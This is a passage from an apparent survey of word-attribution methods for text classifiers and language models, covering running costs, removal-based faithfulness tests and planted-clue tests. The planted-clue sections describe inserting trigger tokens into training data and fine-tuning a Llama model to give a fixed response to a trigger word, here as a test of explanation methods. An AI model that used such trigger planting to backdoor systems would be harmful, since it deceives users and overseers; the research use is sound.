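| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

ReAGent repeatedly replaces tokens with alternatives from a RoBERTa model and tracks how the prediction changes. Value Zeroing sets tokens' representations inside the network to zero and measures the effect. Both need many forward passes. On Llama, ReAGent took about 28 times as long as the plain gradient, and Value Zeroing took about 72 times as long. Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 rounds of replacement to keep the computation manageable, and it would have been slower without that limit.

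Reading off attention weights takes little more than a forward pass, so a forward pass probably takes about 0.31 seconds. The plain gradient took about twice that on Llama, which suggests that its backward pass took about as long as a forward pass, rather than twice as long.

Integrated gradients with 16 steps took about 10 times as long as the plain gradient, even though it needs 16 times as many passes. Processing the points in batches of eight probably explains much of the difference. If time grows in proportion to the number of steps, 50 steps would take about 20 seconds.

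Huang and Chan did not time leave-one-out, LIME or Shapley sampling. At 0.31 seconds per forward pass, leave-one-out on a 200-word review would take about a minute without batching, similar to Value Zeroing.

Which method is more demanding to run can depend on the software. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used LIME with 500 samples (500 units) and integrated gradients with 25 steps (75 units), yet it describes integrated gradients as the more demanding method. This may be because LIME ran on a speed-optimised version of the models, while integrated gradients ran on the original release.

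### Memory

A forward pass can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. A backward pass uses those outputs to compute derivatives, so the program must keep them all in memory, as *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) explains. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) estimates that, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the memory for these outputs grows linearly with the length of the text, while the memory for everything else stays the same. A GPU that can classify a long document may therefore have too little memory to compute gradients for it.

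Integrated gradients require storing outputs for every point in a batch, so with eight points at a time, these outputs take eight times as much memory as they do for a plain gradient. Smaller batches use less memory but make the run longer. Huang and Chan chose 16 steps and batches of eight as a compromise between stable scores and memory use.

Gradient checkpointing also trades time for memory. The program stores the outputs of only some layers and recomputes the others during the backward pass. In a 100-layer network, for example, it might store the output of every tenth layer and recompute layers 91 to 99 from layer 90 when it needs them. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the memory needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, and the recomputation adds one forward pass. A plain gradient then takes 4 units instead of 3, still far fewer than leave-one-out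 takes on all but the shortest texts.

### Access and paid calls

Gradient methods need the model's weights, and the model's output must be differentiable with respect to the embeddings. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists them as suitable only for differentiable models, and masking methods as suitable for any model. Of the two, only masking therefore works on a classifier built from decision trees or on a commercial model available only through a paid API.

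On a paid interface, every masked text costs money. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 prompts with LIME, using 1,000 masked versions of each, would cost more than $100 for the 50,000 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Short reviews are cheaper to explain. Suppose a 200-word review and its instruction take 300 tokens, and that masking doesn't shorten them. At the price Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4o, $2.50 per million input tokens, one explanation costs about $0.15 with leave-one-out, $0.75 with LIME and $3.70 with Shapley sampling. These sums are trivial for one disputed decision, but explaining 10,000 reviews would cost about $1,500, $7,500 and $37,000.

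Liu and colleagues cut costs by explaining a cheaper model, the proxy, instead of the expensive one. They first test on a sample of texts whether LIME explanations of the proxy predict the expensive model's behaviour on masked texts nearly as well as explanations of the expensive model itself. If the proxy passes, they use it only for texts to which both models give the same answer. The method cut costs by 88% and kept over 90% of the explanations' accuracy. The accuracy figure is partly a result of the test, which was designed to admit only proxies that reach 90%.

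The saving also depends on the task. With LIME and GPT-4o, the average proxy made explanations about 9 times cheaper for single sentences from film reviews, but only 3 times cheaper for exam questions.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) also uses a smaller open model. It keeps the closed model's answer fixed and measures how masking the prompt changes the probability that the open model gives to that answer. In both approaches, the scores come from a model that didn't make the decision. Two models can give the same label for different reasons, so these scores are weak evidence of why the closed model rejected a particular person.

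### When cost settles the choice

Running time matters most when there are many texts. At the speeds Huang and Chan report for Llama, scoring a million film reviews on one GPU would take about 7 days with a plain gradient, 75 days with 16-step integrated gradients and 17 months with Value Zeroing. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used LIME and integrated gradients for its collection of more than 85,000 model decisions because a Shapley-based method from earlier work took over 4 minutes per example, which would have added up to about 236 days.

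Larger models and longer texts increase the computation each method needs. Sarpong and Commey consider even integrated gradients computationally prohibitive for a model with a trillion parameters. For a 5,000-word contract, leave-one-out needs 5,001 passes, each taking about 25 times as long as a pass on a 200-word review. In total, leave-one-out takes more than 600 times as long on the contract as on the review, while a plain gradient takes only about 25 times as long.

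The amount of computation rarely matters when explaining a single prediction from an open model. Someone who wants to know why a classifier rejected one application can wait a minute for leave-one-out to run.

A compromise for large collections is to compute a plain gradient and then mask only the 20 words with the largest gradient norms. The forward pass for the gradient also gives the output for the full text, so a 200-word review takes 23 units of compute instead of the 201 needed to mask every word. This approach may miss words whose effect has saturated.

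## Testing the scores by removing highlighted words

A fast method is of little use if its scores don't reflect which words influenced the classifier. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the words the method ranks highest and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those words, its confidence in its original prediction should fall.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later studies use. Suppose a method highlights the set of words $r$ in a text $x$, and the classifier gives its predicted class the probability $f(x)$. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the highlighted words go, and sufficiency is the drop when only they stay:

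$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low number means the highlighted words are sufficient.

In the earlier invented outputs for "dull lifeless film", the probability of "negative" is 0.94 for the full text, 0.78 without "dull" and 0.86 for "dull" alone. A method that highlights "dull" gets a comprehensiveness of 0.94 − 0.78 = 0.16 and a sufficiency of 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08. A method that highlights "film" gets −0.01 and 0.50, so it does worse on both.

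Both measures use the same subtraction, applied to opposite parts of the text. Highlighting "dull" and "lifeless" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.50, and highlighting "film" gives a sufficiency of 0.50, because both calculations run the classifier on "film" alone. However, a method that finds one decisive word and misses three others like it can get a good sufficiency but will get a poor comprehensiveness, because the other three keep the probability high.

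The result also depends on how many words the method may highlight, so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They report the same measures for random scores, because removing almost any words tends to lower a classifier's confidence. In the three-word review, removing one word at random lowers the probability by 0.08 on average, which is half the drop from removing "dull".

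### Resemblance to masking methods

The test removes words and records the change in output, and masking methods compute their scores the same way. When only one word is highlighted, comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score. If the test and the method also share a target and a replacement, leave-one-out always picks the word with the highest comprehensiveness, so no gradient method can score higher. This is no longer guaranteed when the test removes several words, because leave-one-out misses redundant evidence.

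The results in *ERASER* fit the suspicion that the test favours masking. LIME did better than a plain gradient on both measures in six of seven datasets. One of the six was e-SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.44 and the gradient's was 0.18. But LIME would also score higher if it were more faithful, so we can't tell from these results whether the test is biased.

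Atanasova and colleagues got the opposite result with BERT. They masked tokens in steps of 10%, highest scores first, until all were masked, and measured the classifier's performance at each step. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, averaged over five trained classifiers. A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
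| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

The method in the first row multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and takes the L2 norm of the products, so its score is unsigned, unlike the dot product described earlier. Taking the mean of the products instead ranks words exactly as the dot product does, and on e-SNLI it did slightly worse than random. The gap between the L2 norm and the mean is 20 points, larger than the 11-point gap between the best gradient method and LIME.

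Masking methods can therefore score below other methods on a masking test, even though the test resembles them. This is weaker evidence against a bias toward masking methods than it looks, because leave-one-out replaced words with zeros, while the test used mask tokens. LIME's result on e-SNLI also varied widely between the five classifiers, with a standard deviation of 10.8. The study included Shapley sampling too, but its published e-SNLI figure and standard deviation are identical to the random baseline's and may be a copying error.

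On the long film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores, and leave-one-out did far worse than random. Redundancy can't explain the whole gap. It could make leave-one-out scores uninformative in long texts, but uninformative scores should do about as well as random ones.

### Unnatural text

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review and removed its words one by one, in the order given by integrated gradients. The table shows the probability of "positive" after each step, first with unknown tokens in their place and then with the words deleted.

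| Word hidden at this step | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| beautiful | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| solemn | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| The | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When only the word "words" remains, the classifier assigns a 95% probability to the review being positive. The comprehensiveness of the top three words is 0.27 when they are replaced with unknown tokens and 0.11 when they are deleted. These values are low partly because the classifier tends to predict "positive" when almost no text remains, so they don't necessarily mean that the explanation is poor.

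Classifiers also differ in how they respond to masking. On a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier performed almost equally well. Masking the top words one by one never changed RoBERTa's prediction for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic, so there was often no reason for the prediction to change. Crothers and colleagues conclude that the test can compare explanations of one classifier but can't show which of two classifiers is easier to explain.

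Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual complaint about unnatural text, because if a trained classifier's confidence falls after someone replaces a word, the replacement certainly caused the fall. They think the problem is that people expect word scores to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, while on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

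They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a single mask token, so every explanation depends on the classifier's output for that token, which the training data did not determine.

To find the least disruptive replacement, they trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, then removed the same random tokens in five ways. They treated higher accuracy after removal as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced tokens with mask tokens or hid them through the attention mask. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens.

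Words suggested by a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. A plausible word can lower accuracy by carrying false evidence, so this gap doesn't show that fluent text is less natural to the classifier.

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on reduced texts, much as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later did. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points. The next table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for BERT classifiers with and without this added training.

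| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | Integrated gradients, ordinary | LIME, added training | Integrated gradients, added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 52.0 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 47.6 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 33.9 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 39.8 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 11.8 |

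Most values fell after the added training. Hase and colleagues explain that when reduced texts are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. A high comprehensiveness score may therefore be due partly to the unfamiliar input.

LIME beat integrated gradients on all five datasets with both kinds of training, and it also had better sufficiency each time. However, LIME removed words with the attention mask, as the test did, while integrated gradients used mask tokens as the reference. After the added training, LIME's lead narrowed on both measures in every dataset. Some of that lead probably came from how the classifier responded to unfamiliar text, though comparing differently trained classifiers can't prove this.

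The same study also tried a plain gradient and found it much worse than the other methods. But it reduced each gradient to the sum of its entries, and layer normalisation makes that sum nearly zero in BERT, so we can't infer anything about the gradient norm from this result.

Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the words that do best on the test. Their random search tests many random sets of words and keeps the best one. When both methods used about 1,000 passes, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A local search, which starts from ten random sets and keeps small changes that improve the result, did better still.

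Hase et al. accept optimising the test in this way if the classifier has had the added training. I think the success of random search is also a warning that a method can score well by fitting the test. When it does, a good result shows only that removing or keeping these particular words has the measured effect.

### Random sets and a second replacement

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the highlighted words in each text with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep one set, delete or replace all the other tokens, and calculate how much of the original signal remains:

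$$\text{retention}(r) = \frac{f(x_r) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Here $f(x_r)$ is the output when only the words in $r$ remain in the text, and $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty text. The win rate is the share of random sets with a lower retention than the highlighted set. Uninformative scores should give a win rate of about one half.

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. Infilling, which puts words from other texts into the gaps, produces "gorgeous a seductive an". This scores 0.61, so the retention is 0.39. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the explanation has not changed.

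The main study covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Its four English datasets contain single-sentence film reviews, full-length film reviews, sentence pairs from e-SNLI and news articles to sort by topic. For each dataset, Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts and highlighted the top 20% of tokens. The study compares gradients with attention weights but doesn't test any masking-based explanations, so it doesn't show whether gradients or masking is more faithful.

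With deletion, explanations did worse than random (a win rate below 50%) in 18 of 56 settings. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which is half of all the gradient settings. On one short review that praised a film as gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient for Llama 3.1 highlighted "a" and did worse than every random set. On sentence pairs, however, the gradient for the same model had a win rate of 97.2%, the highest in the study.

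Nine of the 18 win rates fell only slightly short, between 45% and 50%, and the tie rule may explain some of these failures. Ties count as losses, and in a very short text the random set is often identical to the highlighted one. With one token highlighted out of five, even random highlighting would win only 40% of the time.

The lowest of the 18 win rates was 29.5%, for GPT-2's gradient on sentence pairs. GPT-2 is the oldest model in the study, and it labelled only about a third of these pairs correctly, no better than guessing among three labels. The gradient's win rate for GPT-2 on this task also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, from 14.7% to 68.6% in a separate check with three prompts.

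Changing from deletion to infilling could reverse a verdict, as these win rates show.

| Explanation, model and task | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient, Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Attention, Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Attention, Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention scores slightly better than the gradient under deletion. With infilling, attention does worse than random and the gradient leads by 41 points.

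Reversals this large were rare. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. By that standard, both replacements led to the same conclusion in 23 of 28 attention comparisons. On short texts, the median gap was under two points. On long reviews, infilling gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

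Infilling can add words from other texts that hint at a label. The study blocks words that clearly signal a label, but not the topic words in news articles. In a check of 490 examples, 3.7% contained such hints, which made no significant difference to the win rate. Unknown tokens worked much worse for GPT-2, cutting the win rate of attention on short film reviews from 59.8% to 12.9%.

A smaller experiment with BERT does include LIME, and the results depend on the length of the text. On single-sentence film reviews, retention was 0.62 for LIME and 0.39 for the gradient. On full-length reviews, it was 0.18 for LIME and 0.52 for the gradient. The gradient beat random sets of words by a statistically significant margin on 57% of the full-length reviews, while LIME did so on none. On the other three datasets, no method significantly beat random words on any text.

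Comparing against random removals can change the verdict as much as the choice of replacement does. In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps from the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Raw comprehensiveness and the win rate gave different verdicts in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the result looked good only by raw comprehensiveness. In one case, removing the chosen steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but these steps beat only 19% of the random sets.

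### Keeping the same amount of text

A comparison is also unfair if one method keeps more of the text than another. This can happen in "soft" tests, which keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set its embedding to zero otherwise. A method with higher average scores then keeps more tokens, even if those tokens matter little to the classifier.

Huang and Chan found this fault in an earlier soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132, while integrated gradients kept about 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores also beat attention, Value Zeroing and the other gradient methods, mainly because they kept more words.

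Their remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first would keep 1.26 tokens on average and the second 1.8, although both rank the tokens the same way. For $\pi = 0.6$, the first method needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns its scores into those of the second, so both methods get the same result.

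Huang and Chan call the new measures π-Soft-NS, for keeping the important tokens, and π-Soft-NC, for removing them. Both use the change in the model's next-token probabilities, divided by the change when every embedding is zero. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. A higher score is better for both measures.

The experiments used Llama and Mistral models on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. When the test kept the important tokens, every method beat random scores on average. The plain gradient averaged 0.50 on one model and 0.47 on the other. Of the two masking methods, Value Zeroing averaged 0.50 and 0.46, and ReAGent averaged 0.46 and 0.42. Random scores averaged 0.43 and 0.37.

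No method consistently scored best when the important tokens were removed. On one model, the plain gradient averaged 0.88 and Value Zeroing 0.77, but this lead came entirely from BoolQ, where the values were unusually large. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing led 0.57 to 0.54. On the other model, Value Zeroing led 0.52 to 0.49 on average over all five datasets.

Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own combination of gradients and attention, had the best average on both models in this removal test. But on single-sentence film reviews, random scores beat all seven established methods on both models and also beat Grad-ELLM on one of them.

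Equal retention makes the comparison fairer, but the zero vectors are still unnatural input. Also, the methods beat random scores mostly when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

### Gradients and masking on six language models

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient and masking methods on six small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The gradient methods were gradient times input and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. The masking methods were LIME, leave-one-out and ReAGent.

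They also tested their own score, which compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. They compute the second probability by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. This resembles Harbecke and Alt's averaging over likely replacements but needs no second language model.

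Besides comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve, the study measures infidelity, the average squared error from using the scores to predict the effect of random changes to the text. In "dull lifeless film", hiding both adjectives lowers the probability by 0.50. Using the leave-one-out scores to predict this drop gives 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26, a squared error of 0.058, while the Shapley values give 0.47, a squared error of 0.001. Infidelity therefore tests the size of the scores, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words rank highest.

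Shilpika and colleagues report that their own score was usually the best or close to it, but they don't say whether gradients or masking works better. With only seven prompts, the study is also too small to settle the question, and its models continue a text or answer a question instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes.

### A protocol for testing word scores

Basu and Chakraborty recommend at least two replacements and a comparison with random words. Together with the other findings, this suggests the following procedure:

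1. Fix one classifier and one target, and compare methods only on that classifier.
2. Highlight the same number of words for every method, and repeat the test at several cut-offs, such as 10%, 20% and 50%.
3. Draw 50 random sets of the same size from each text.
4. Remove each set and record the output, then keep only that set and record it again.
5. Repeat step 4 with a different replacement. Mask tokens and deletion are a reasonable pair for BERT, and deletion and infilling for a model without a mask token. If a masking method is among those tested, at least one replacement should differ from its own.
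6. Report the win rate against the random sets separately for each replacement, and treat a disagreement between them as uncertainty about the method.

At one cut-off, testing one method on one text takes 205 classifier runs: one for the full text, and 51 for each of the four ways to combine removing or keeping words with the two replacements. Computing leave-one-out scores for a 200-word review takes about as many runs. Each additional method adds only four runs, because it can reuse the random sets.

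## Testing the scores on planted clues and retrained models

Removal tests evaluate word scores when no one knows which words the classifier used. Researchers can instead plant a clue so that they know the right answer. They train a classifier on texts in which a particular token decides the label, confirm that the classifier relies on that token, and check whether each method ranks it first.

### Planting a clue

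Real classifiers sometimes learn clues of this kind. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues created artificial clues in five steps:

1. Pick a text from an ordinary dataset and insert tokens that appear nowhere else in the data, such as #0 or #1.
2. Give the text the label that the planted tokens dictate, whatever the other words suggest.
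3. Add enough of these texts to make the dataset 20% larger, and train a classifier on the mixture.
4. Train another classifier on the original data alone.
5. Test both classifiers on texts that all contain the clue.

The classifiers trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing, so the classifiers trained on the mixture must have used the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 points or less on average.

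Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of clue. In the single-token clue, the presence of #0 or #1 alone decides the label. In the token-in-context clue, #0 or #1 decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair clue, #0 and #1 both appear, and the first one decides the label. For the two-token clues, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier had to learn the combination.

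They planted each clue in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not (Toxicity). For each combination of clue and dataset, they trained a BERT model and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

### Results on BERT and an LSTM

Precision is the share of the clue's tokens that a method ranks first, for a one-token clue, or in the first two places, for a two-token clue. A method that always finds only one token of a pair has a precision of 0.5. Random scores have a precision of 0.1 or less. This table gives the precision for BERT.

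| Dataset and clue | Gradient norm | LIME, 3,000 samples | Integrated gradients, mask reference | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
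| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The gradient norm found nearly every clue. LIME did as well on single-token clues but often missed part of a two-token clue. The LSTM results were very different. Integrated gradients used unknown-word tokens as the reference in these tests.

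| Dataset and clue | Gradient norm | LIME, 3,000 samples | Integrated gradients, unknown-token reference | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
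| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

On the LSTM, the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, a reader would have to go about 50 places down its ranking, on average, to find both tokens, compared with two places for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

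Methods that did well on a simple clue did not always do well on a harder one. Gradient times input found every single-token clue on the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the clue was a token in context in the long reviews. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences in the tables may be due to chance.

### Choices that change the result

Taking the mean of each gradient vector instead of its norm lowered precision on BERT from at least 0.87 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think using the mean explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

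Layer normalisation probably caused the poor result, because it leaves only rounding error in the mean gradient. A planted token with a very large gradient can also have a large rounding error, but the error's sign is random, so the token may end up at either end of the ranking. The IMDB results fit this explanation. The mean gradient ranked the single planted token first in 41% of reviews, yet the token's average rank was 132 in reviews of roughly 240 tokens, so it must often have been near the bottom in the rest.

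Gradient times input shows a similar pattern on BERT. It ranked the single token first in 59% of the long reviews, but the average rank was 106, so in the other reviews the token must usually have ranked at or near the bottom. Its score was apparently large but often had the wrong sign. Ranking tokens by absolute value would probably have found the clue much more often.

The reference input also mattered for integrated gradients. For a single token in SST-2, precision on BERT was 0.79 with padding tokens, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.29 with zero vectors. In the long reviews, precision was 0.99 with mask tokens but only 0.28 with padding tokens.

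With a zero reference, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests, whether they used 100 steps or 1,000. This is what should happen if the path shrinks vectors that go straight into layer normalisation, which cancels the rescaling. Then $S(\alpha x) = S(x)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla S(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla S(x)$$

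Every point on the path therefore ranks the tokens as gradient times input does, and adding more points can't change the order.

Using probabilities instead of logits made little difference to the other gradient methods, but it affected integrated gradients. With mask tokens as the reference and 1,000 steps, precision for a single token in the Wikipedia comments was 0.70 with logits and 0.28 with probabilities. At any one point, switching to probabilities multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor, but this factor changes along the path, so some points count more than others.

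LIME was more precise with more samples. For the same clue on BERT, its precision was 0.67 with 100 samples, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Precision also depended on how words were removed. For a token in context in SST-2, it was 0.88 with unknown tokens, 0.62 with mask tokens and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning sometimes replaced words with unknown tokens but never with mask tokens, so the classifier was better adapted to unknown tokens.

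### Weaker clues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier tests used only extreme clues. They instead planted actors' names in film reviews, one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones, and used GPT-2 as the classifier.

Planting the names in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the classifier. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. The classifier still used the rest of the review, so the planted name was not necessarily the most important word. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested whether a method scored the planted name higher than a random name in the same review.

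LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. Eshuijs and colleagues also developed a method that uses the attention heads with the most direct effect on the label. It separated the names about as well as LIME did, but needed one forward pass instead of 3,000. They did not test the gradient norm.

### Planted clues in large language models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured the share of the total score that each method assigned to the trigger.

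| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 |

This test suits leave-one-out very well. Removing any other word leaves the trigger in place and the response unchanged, so only the trigger gets a score. Shapley sampling, LIME and KernelSHAP also use prompts without the trigger, where other words can still affect the probability of the fixed response. If the output depended on the trigger alone, exact Shapley values would also give it all the credit, so the effects of other words or sampling error must account for the third of the credit that the trigger doesn't get.

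Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because the straight path passes through vectors that belong to no token. The table comes from a version of the model trained to respond more reliably to the trigger. On a less reliable version, the methods ranked in the same order, but none put more than 8% of the score on the trigger.

A researcher can also plant a clue in the prompt, without any training. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) does this with models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in one forward pass. The model is instructed to classify a routine medical note as "immediate" if the note contains a code word such as "velvet". Without this rule, the probability of "immediate" is below 2%. In some of the 86 cases, either of two code words is enough, and in others both must appear.

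In one illustration from Delaunay, removing one of two redundant warning signs lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Calculating Shapley values from the log-odds reduces this saturation and requires no extra runs. For "either word" rules, an analysis of word-pair interactions identified the rule in 89% to 100% of cases with log-odds and 57% to 82% with probabilities. For rules that required both words, log-odds and probabilities worked about equally well.

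Neither study of large language models tested the gradient norm, so its success on BERT may not carry over to them.

### Mosaics of opposing sentences

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids artificial tokens by joining real texts into a mosaic. Half of the texts belong to the class being explained and half to other classes. The mosaic includes only texts that the classifier labels correctly when given each one alone. Evidence for the class should lie in the texts that belong to it, and evidence against it in the others.

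The TextFocus score is the share of total credit that a method puts in the right place. Suppose a mosaic joins a negative sentence of two tokens with a positive one of four, and the class to explain is "negative". Token scores should then be positive in the negative sentence and negative in the positive one. A method scores the two tokens of the negative sentence 0.5 and −0.1, and the four tokens of the positive one −0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. Dividing the absolute scores by sentence length gives 0.25 correct and 0.05 misplaced credit in the negative sentence, and 0.15 and 0.05 in the positive one. The TextFocus score is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, while random scores would average about 0.5.

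On classifiers built from DistilBERT, integrated gradients scored 0.92 on SST-2, 0.83 on IMDB and 0.94 on tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85 on the same datasets. The plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values scored close to 0.5. When Mariotti and colleagues gave the network random weights, integrated gradients' average score on SST-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should.

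The plain gradient's result is not evidence about the gradient norm, because Mariotti and colleagues needed signed scores and so took the mean of each gradient vector. The good result for integrated gradients is compatible with their weaker results on planted tokens, since a method can assign most of the total score to the right sentence and still rank the wrong word first.

The right answer is less certain in real texts. A positive review may criticise the script, so counting that criticism as evidence for "negative" could be correct, even though TextFocus treats it as an error. A mosaic of opposing reviews also differs from the classifier's training texts.

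### Ordinary, diffuse evidence

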